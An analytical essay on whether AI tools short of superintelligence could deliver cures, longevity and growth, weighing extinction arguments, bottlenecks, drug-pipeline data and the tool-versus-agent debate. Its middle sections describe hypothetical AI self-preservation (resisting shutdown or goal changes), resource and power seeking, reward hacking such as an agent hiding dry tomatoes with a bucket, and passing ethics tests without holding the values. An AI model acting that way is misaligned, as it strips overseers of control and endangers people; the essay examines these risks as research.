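# Can the benefits of advanced AI be had without superintelligence and its risk of extinction?

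## The question and what is needed to follow it

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, but many leading AI companies say they intend to within about a decade. Some people expect it to bring abundance, meaning very high living standards, cheap goods and much better health, perhaps including an end to ageing. Some expect it to kill every human being. Many expect both, which raises the question of whether the world could have the abundance without building superintelligence.

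Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state the fear of extinction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean it literally, but with a condition that the title omits. In a sentence quoted in a Lawfare review, they refer to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". They do not claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible in principle.

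The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, and everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. Bostrom thinks launching superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, and he models the best time to launch it.

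Both slogans leave out a third option, which is to develop AI tools without building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity" but calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. If the tools can deliver those benefits on their own, Bostrom's patient can recover with medicine and postpone the operation.

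### The terms, and a line that is hard to place

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps. It might run a series of laboratory experiments, for example, rather than answer one question about chemistry. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend or value.

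Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies as a result of a given course of action. Existential risk also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but machines hold power over them forever. For example, the same course of action could carry an extinction risk of 5% and an existential risk of 15%.

People disagree about where AGI stops and superintelligence starts, partly because "general" and "super" describe different qualities. The science journalist George Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate (*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, September 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Joscha Bach, who helped pioneer the term "AGI", thinks today's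 systems fall short, because a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the entire internet first. Others now use "AGI" to mean something well above human level. More evidence about what the machines can do may not settle the disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of general intelligence, in which the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

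Even careful definitions leave a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets AGI at roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is lower than the definition above. By its definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. A system that equals human experts at everything and surpasses them at nothing would fall in between, though the team concedes that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They see intelligence as a continuum, so they are not much concerned with exact thresholds, and Bostrom declines to draw the line at all.

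*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a machine can be dangerous before anyone has defined intelligence, just as a forest fire can burn someone who doesn't understand combustion. That seems right, but the definition matters more to anyone who wants the world to stop AI development at a set level of capability. A rule against machines that outperform every individual human would forbid a good deal that a rule against machines that outperform whole research fields would allow.

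As of December 2026, AI is far beyond most people at some kinds of work and uneven at others. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions. Genewein and colleagues list other feats of this year's systems. AI proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It rewrote a 500,000-line program in another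 programming language in under two weeks, and it found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Whether today's AI is AGI depends on the definition, but it is not yet superintelligence on either of the definitions given here.

### Why superintelligence might kill everyone

The argument for extinction risk starts from the idea that human ability is not a natural limit. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and played it better than any human within three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Genewein and colleagues add that people can copy a digital mind with its memories intact, and that the copies can pool what they learn. MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the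 clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week would give them about two hundred years of thinking time. MIRI grants that experiments would not speed up in proportion, and Genewein and colleagues stress that physics and mathematics would still constrain a superintelligence. But the argument requires only a machine that would win a conflict with us, not an all-powerful one.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good goals the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. On this view, a machine could have the highest degree of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

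Bostrom disputes the objection that anything so clever would work out that people matter. He argues that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts, even if such facts exist and move everyone who fully grasps them. He claims only that such an agent is possible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals. The sand-counter has a reason to resist being switched off, because the counting would stop. It has a reason to prevent anyone from rewriting its goal, because its future self would then not count sand. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, which would let it count faster and check the total again. A machine whose goal was to cure cancer would have similar reasons to do all of these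 things, and neither machine would need to hate people or have an instinct for survival.

MIRI carries the reasoning on to extinction. People depend on air, water, sunlight and land that a machine could put to other uses, and people are also a threat, because they might build a rival machine. This last stretch is a separate step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument has six premises:

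1. It will become possible and affordable, by 2070, to build powerful agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

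The sixth premise can be true without anyone dying, so someone could accept all six premises and still doubt that a machine in control would kill everyone.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the step from "power is useful" to "agents will take it" is much weaker than it looks. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. For the extinction argument to work, agents must want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that they would find it acceptable to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad examines the leading informal and mathematical arguments and finds none that establishes this.

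*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a middle position. To avoid assuming anything about an agent's goals, Tarsney imagines drawing them at random, so that every possible outcome gets a value and none is favoured in advance. A goal is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Power is convergent in this sense, but the result often predicts little, because many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This gives some support to those who worry about superintelligence, since a superintelligence might have such a chance. It does not settle Thorstad's doubts, though, because training does not draw goals at random, and much depends on which goals it produces.

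MIRI answers that training does not reliably produce the goals that developers want. Engineers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They adjust a very large network until its outputs score well, and the goals it learns may differ from the intended ones once circumstances change. Similarly, natural selection favoured the spread of genes, but it left humans with a taste for sugar and fat that served them well only until junk food was invented. Small failures of this kind are easy to find in machines. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head, and another that learned to open chests with keys and then hoarded the keys. MIRI adds that developers may get only one attempt at superintelligence. Nobody can find out how a machine behaves when it has a real chance to take over without giving it that chance.

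Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand a great deal about morality. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave the right reasons. MIRI would reply that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. MIRI has the stronger argument here, because an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do with real power. But Thorstad is also right that no known failure of training comes near the scale MIRI's argument requires. The evidence is compatible with very different estimates of the risk. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable figure,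 and in April 2024 said that the risk was really more than half.

Many sceptics reject the first step of the argument. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. Newport also thinks that useful AI can keep improving without the pursuit of superintelligence, which is much the same hope as the Future of Life Institute's, though reached from the opposite starting point.

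### Whose lives count

How bad a 10% chance of extinction would be depends partly on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the interests of people whose existence depends on what we choose.

Suppose the world can launch superintelligence today with a 10% risk of extinction, or wait 150 years and face a 1% risk. If the launch goes well, everyone alive at the time gets a very long and healthy life. Everyone alive today will be dead in 150 years, so waiting gives them only an ordinary lifespan, while launching now gives them a 90% chance of a far better one. On the person-affecting view, there is a strong case for launching now, even though the deaths of eight billion people would be a terrible loss on that view too. On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction also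 includes everyone who might have lived later. If that is a trillion people (a figure chosen only for illustration), the extra nine percentage points of risk mean an average loss of 90 billion future lives, more than eleven times the number of people alive today.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He does note his earlier result that, on the impersonal view, very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. His choice of view explains part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, but I doubt it explains most of it.

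 Yudkowsky and Soares think death so close to certain that launching would be a bad bargain for people alive today as well.

### Three conditions for separation

If we could get the benefits of advanced AI without superintelligence, we would not need to weigh them against its risk of extinction. This would require three conditions to hold. AI less capable than superintelligence must be able to provide the benefits, that AI must be safe enough, and the world must be able to avoid building superintelligence. Any one of these conditions can fail even if the other two hold.

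Suppose every country keeps its AI systems below the capability limit and those systems do no serious harm, but they cannot solve ageing. People get better software and somewhat better drugs, and most of the 170,000 daily deaths continue. Bostrom expects something like this, at least in the short run. He doubts that systems just below AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world.

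Or suppose the cures arrive and nobody builds a superintelligence, but the systems that design the medicines also help someone design a pathogen. Bostrom mentions this danger too, along with swarms of autonomous drones and the risk that rivalry over AI sets off a major war. An AI system could help a few people kill many others without being smarter than all of humanity.

Even if safe and modest systems deliver everything people hoped for, one company or government could still press on toward superintelligence. MIRI notes that halting a careful project does not stop a careless one. The motive to press on could be strong. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. A government that believes this would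 still have a reason to continue after its hospitals had good AI.

Separation is harder than it may sound because it needs all three conditions. Someone who gives the first an 80% chance, and each of the others 80% given that the ones before it hold, should put the chance of all three at about 51%. Moving the line also makes some conditions easier to meet and others harder. A high line allows very capable systems, which makes cures likelier, but those systems are more dangerous in themselves and closer to superintelligence. Systems below a low line are easier to keep safe but may not be capable enough to cure ageing.

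## What abundance consists of, and how much of it needs superintelligence

The abundance people expect from AI includes cures for diseases, slower or reversed ageing, much faster economic growth, and cheap energy and goods. Each faces different obstacles. A cancer drug has to pass trials in patients. A treatment for ageing does too, and ageing takes decades to show. Cheap energy requires building power stations. So the world might get some of these benefits from modest AI but have to wait much longer for others.

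Most of the promised extra life would come from treating ageing. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at about 40 years. If everyone permanently had a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying, roughly 0.07% a year, it would be about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). He also considers a case in which ageing remains untreated and people gain only 20 years, which would be huge by medical standards but a tiny part of what he hopes for.

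### Amodei's version of the promise

The most detailed optimistic case is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" because millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed. Each could work alone on a task for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment through a computer.

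The powerful AI that Amodei's essay describes is close to superintelligence, and may well qualify as it. MIRI's minimum picture was a small nation of brilliant scientists working at ten thousand times human speed, so the two differ mainly in how fast the scientists think. Amodei's essay is therefore weak support for the claim that much less capable AI could provide these benefits. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that this same powerful AI is the kind that worries him. The first essay is still useful because much of it concerns what intelligence cannot speed up.

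Amodei lists five limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow progress. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits eventually, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

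His forecast for medicine assumes that most progress in biology comes from a few major discoveries. He thinks perhaps one a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines are examples. He believes more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria contain CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. And since many discoveries don't depend on each other, researchers could pursue them at the same time. A tenfold rate would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts a hundredfold rate is possible, because too many slow experiments would have to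 work the first time.

This is an educated guess, as Amodei says. The same names might also recur because early success brings money, equipment and good students, in which case extra intelligence would help less than he thinks. Some of his forecasts also go beyond the trends he cites. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take about 148 years.

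Amodei suggests that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The twentieth-century gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would require different methods.

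He is less confident about economic growth, because economies involve many human constraints. In what he calls a "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. That would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which he puts at about $2,000, to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He mentions energy and manufacturing among the benefits of AI but says little about how they would become cheap.

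### Bottlenecks

According to the bottleneck argument, speeding up one stage of a process helps only until the other stages take up nearly all of the time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three for research and seven for trials. AI that makes the research ten times faster cuts the total to 7.3 years, and infinitely fast research would cut it only to seven.

People often use the argument to play down what AI can do, but it also implies a limit on what superintelligence could add to lesser AI. In the example, the lesser system cuts the research to less than four months, so a superintelligence that only did research could save less than four months more. Anyone who thinks trials will hold back ordinary AI has to explain why they would not hold back superintelligence too.

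Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a very large study. Regulators move faster when a treatment works well, and they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks it is realistic for very good drugs to take about a year from start to finish. If better design cut the trials in the example from seven years to one, it would save far more time than any speed-up in the research. The question is then whether designing such good drugs takes superintelligence.

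Better design would also mean fewer failures. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual pass rates, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 70% of drugs get through phase 1, which tests safety. About 33% of those get through phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25–30% of those get through phase 3, which tests it in up to 3,000 patients. So about 6% of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. If AI chose candidates so well that 90% passed each phase, 73% would pass all three. The same number of drugs entering trials would then produce more than ten times as many medicines, even if trials took as long as they do now.

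Either greater intelligence or better data might achieve that. According to DeepTech's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒* (2026), the machine-learning pioneer Daphne Koller warns that the next generation of drug discovery needs a thousand times more data. If she is right, a laboratory that produced this data could help patients more than a smarter model without it.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. His model treats production as a large set of tasks that complement each other, so that more of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. A builder with unlimited architectural drawings still needs concrete. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is below 1 for tasks of this kind. Let β be the share of tasks that machines can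 do. If machine output in those tasks became unlimited and all the workers moved to the remaining tasks, total output would rise, compared with an economy without automation, by a factor of

(1 / (1 − β))^(1 / (1 − σ)).

If σ is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, automating half of all tasks could raise output at most 4-fold, automating 90% at most 100-fold, and automating 99% at most 10,000-fold. These limits already assume unlimited machine output on the automated tasks, so making machines better at those tasks would not raise them, but automating more tasks would. In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how far it surpasses people at any one task.

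The ceiling on growth disappears if machines can do everything. Jones shows that growth could explode if AI took over every task in research. The AI might not need to be better than people at any of these tasks, so AGI could be enough, given robots for the physical work. Tools that always need a person to direct them could not remove the ceiling this way, because directing them would still be a human task. Very rapid growth may therefore be possible without superintelligence, but probably not without giving AI a great deal of independence.

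Past growth gives some reason for caution about how fast AI will bring abundance. Jones notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. On a pessimistic reading, AI is just the latest idea that keeps growth from slowing down. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but over about thirty years instead of five.

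### Aguirre, Bostrom, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can have nearly all the benefits without AGI or superintelligence. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep The Future Human, he proposes tool AI, meaning AI that people keep under their direction by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability. He notes that many of the most capable systems are already narrow. He argues that the world has plenty of nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and could give them much better tools instead of replacing them with "a million digital geniuses".

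Aguirre admits that cures and very long lives would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost", but says almost everyone would still share in the rewards if the world waited until it could build AGI safely. Whether they would depends on how long the wait is. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or nearly 8% of those now alive. Most of today's adults would die before a fifty-year delay ended.

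Amodei's forecast depends on AI that acts as a "virtual biologist", choosing and running experiments and inventing new methods, rather than as a tool for analysing data. Aguirre wants to rule out that kind of AI. If human scientists still have to choose the experiments and methods, their time becomes a bottleneck. Aguirre's tools could make each scientist far more productive, but they could not create millions of new ones.

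Bostrom thinks superintelligence would make rejuvenation "realistic and imminent", but he doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, partly because of clinical trials. His models assume that mortality drops as soon as a launch succeeds, yet treatments designed by a superintelligence would also need testing and manufacturing. A superintelligence might be able to predict their effects well enough to make most trials unnecessary, and the case for rapid rejuvenation depends on that.

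Bostrom leaves some room for Aguirre's hope. He accepts that specialised or less advanced AI could in principle produce an anti-ageing therapy, and finds this more plausible if AGI is several decades away. Such a therapy would change his calculation. If people could expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% in five years, waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence would carry about the same risk of death as waiting nine and a half years at today's rate of decline, because the first five years would count in full and the other 45 at a tenth.

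The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence are misplaced. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations, each of which has its own speed limits.

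Their later guide, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, says that the benefits of AI arrive when people use it, and that a more capable model does not remove the barriers to using it. AI often speeds up work that was not the bottleneck, because earlier technology had already made the easy improvements to that work. The guide notes that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of US doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but they show people leaving useful capabilities unused.

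If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the world would lose little by stopping short of superintelligence, because hospitals, regulators and firms would still determine how quickly the benefits arrived. Their argument seems stronger for the economy than for medicine. Amodei points out that drugs are slow to develop, but people generally use them once they exist. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

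### What AI had delivered by the end of 2026

AI's clearest success in biology is AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold did much better than the physical models scientists had carefully designed over decades, even though it can't plan an experiment or write text. It is the best evidence for Aguirre's view that an AI system can be superhuman at something valuable and remain a tool.

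Medicines have come more slowly. The FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). But IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an analysis that counted 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials, 60 of which had completed phase 1.

One of the most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. Its developer used specialised AI systems, so this too is the work of narrow AI. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says the company now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. If trials then take seven years, as in the earlier example, the total falls from between 9.5 and 11 years to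 about 8.1, a saving of 15–27% based on the company's own figures. PharmaVoice reports that rentosertib improved lung function in a small phase 2 study and is moving into a phase 3 trial in China that lasts 52 weeks, nearly as long as the company says it needs to find a molecule.

Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, is closer to approval, but people dispute whether AI discovered it. Nimbus, the company that found the molecule, used machine learning and physics-based simulations. In a direct comparison, the drug completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for a rival pill, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports. The FDA plans to decide in mid-March 2027. Approval would show that narrow methods can contribute to a good medicine, whether or not the drug counts as discovered by AI.

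DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) describes two more results from August 2026. Moderna and Merck announced that their personalised cancer vaccine had met its main goal in a phase 3 melanoma trial. Machine learning helps to design each patient's vaccine, which is another narrow use. Anthropic announced that Claude, a general system, had designed new proteins that bind to several chosen targets. Claude operated specialised models and research tools, doing the work of the scientist who would normally use them. This is closer to Amodei's virtual biologist than to Aguirre's proposal, although the proteins are a laboratory result and not a treatment.

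Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, remark that rhetoric is no substitute for results. The trade editor Ray Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is optimistic about better drugs but highly doubtful that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. The lack of approvals is limited evidence about today's AI, because any drug that had finished its trials by 2026 must have started them years earlier, with the AI of that time. The effect of the 2026 models on medicine may not be visible until the 2030s.

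Mathematics has no clinical trials, and progress there has been much faster. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

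A model that can take on problems from across mathematics in this way is much more general than AlphaFold, but still short of superintelligence as defined earlier. The proofs therefore show that AI short of superintelligence can answer questions that experts had failed to answer for decades. We would expect this if the bottleneck argument is right, since a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover.

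In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running Claude, a general AI system, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is nearly 20,000 hours of work, about as many as a full-time researcher works in ten years. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN covered the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

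The finding supports Amodei's belief that people already have data containing important undiscovered results if the agents found the system independently, but much less so if people pointed them toward it. Either way, as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes did. CRISPR was first put to use 25 years after it was discovered, and a database search, however fast, covers only the first step.

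Software offers a test of the bottleneck argument outside science. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). The coding tools they studied run on general models. The two figures could fit together if coding made up 36% of the work behind a release, because making it 2.8 times as fast would increase releases by 30%. Even instant coding would then increase them by only 56%, unless AI also took over some of the testing, planning and other work. This suggests that better coding models alone would not make software abundant, even if they were superintelligent.

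None of these results shows that AI can slow human ageing, the part of the promise for which Bostrom's case is strongest. Amodei guesses that the most important missing piece is a reliable biomarker, a measurement that quickly shows whether a treatment is slowing ageing. To be reliable, it would have to be something a drug could not improve without also improving the patient's health. Without such a biomarker, researchers might have to follow patients for decades to learn whether a drug lengthens life, even if a very clever AI designed it. A reliable one would let them test many treatments in a few years, perhaps using nothing more than good tools. Whether slowing ageing needs superintelligence may depend on how hard the biomarker is to find and how long it takes to confirm that it predicts who lives longer.

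## Why usefulness and danger may come from the same properties

Amodei's "virtual biologist" would be far more valuable than a program that only searches research papers, but the abilities that make it valuable would also make it hard to control. If it works alone for a week, a serious mistake can go unnoticed for days. If it plans over months, it can carry out a harmful plan through steps that each look harmless. Its broad knowledge could include how to get past the laboratory's security. Once it has improved itself, earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

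If usefulness and danger always come together like this, the first two conditions for separation cannot both hold. Any AI capable enough to deliver the benefits would be too dangerous to run, whether or not it counted as a superintelligence.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, traces the connection between usefulness and danger to the effort of giving detailed instructions. A car owner tells a mechanic about an odd noise and leaves the mechanic to find the cause, because working out every step in advance would defeat the purpose of hiring one. An AI that people can use in the same way has to set its own intermediate goals. A factory-cleaning robot that can obtain its own supplies will clean more than one that can't, so its owners might train it to acquire resources. But it might take supplies that belong to someone else, and a far more capable machine might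 take much more. Thompson does not think this must end in catastrophe. Even a superintelligence that cared nothing for people might gain more by trading with them or taxing them than by ruining them, in which case they would survive but no longer be in control.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

The best-known exchange on whether people can avoid this problem began with Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation now called MIRI for taking for granted that an AGI would be an agent.

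In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result, given their data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it and explains the likely consequences. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. It has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work this way too, and that people should expect it to, since practically all software already could. A tool that needed more data could recommend how to collect it, and one that helped improve itself could stop after a set number of rounds.

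Karnofsky thought that switching on a vastly superhuman agent would carry a more than 90% chance of disaster, even if a hundred experts had checked its goals and agreed that they were safe.

Yudkowsky replied later that year that telling an AI only to make suggestions does not specify how to build it. He argued that an advanced tool would work much like an agent internally, because it too would need a detailed model of the world, a way to search for plans and an understanding of what its user wanted. It would also have to explain its plans, which would be hard. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, for example, its users could not work out how the protein would fold, so they would have to trust the answer.

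Requiring the tool to give understandable answers that turn out to be true can also go wrong. If a patient asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the tool might answer that death was certain and close. If the patient despaired and died as a result, they would have understood the answer, the prediction would have come true, and the disease would be gone at no cost. Yudkowsky did not rule out that an advisory system might be the best design, but he denied that choosing one would remove the difficult part of the work.

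His objection is strongest where people cannot check the advice. Researchers could test the cancer protein in cells and animals before giving it to anyone. That is much safer than trusting the tool, but the tests would find only the kinds of harm the researchers looked for.

Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky was wrong about ordinary software. Computers rearrange their memory and trading programs place orders without a person approving each step, but people mostly notice the programs that require their input.

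### Gwern's two arguments

Gwern Branwen takes this last point much further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools in the market and also be more intelligent.

The economic argument applies the bottleneck reasoning to people. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. As the software improves, the supervisor accounts for a larger share of the delay. Suppose a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of human checking. Removing the checker saves a tenth of the time. If better machines cut the nine hours to six minutes, removing the checker makes the whole job eleven times as fast.

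People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among moves the computer suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side made mistakes, sometimes just by clicking the wrong square.

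Gwern argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when to hold back, because an agent can do whatever a tool does by choosing not to act. The agent will often be better, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug kills a cell culture above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and an AI has to find that dose to within one milligram. Using random doses, it will need roughly a thousand tests. If it can choose the doses, it can try 500 first and halve the remaining range each time, so ten tests are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In simple problems like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to bring the error down to ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

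Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels. A neural network does better if it can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep calculating. Automatic searches can find better designs for the network. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, reached professional strength by learning to predict moves in human games, but became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained. A tool that learns from a fixed set of data cannot explore new positions in this way, and Gwern expects this disadvantage to grow as problems get harder.

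*Tools want to become agents* argues that the most capable resource a tool's owner has may be the AI itself. If the owner asks for the best possible plan, the tool may therefore recommend letting the AI carry it out. Despite the paper's title, the tool can recommend this without wanting to become an agent.

Gwern argues persuasively that choice is valuable, but treats very different freedoms as if they were the same. Choosing which photograph to study next is very different from controlling a laboratory or a bank account, and a developer could allow the first without allowing the second. In the drug example, the AI could recommend each dose and a technician could decide whether to test it, much as Karnofsky proposed. That would keep nearly all of the gain and require ten approvals.

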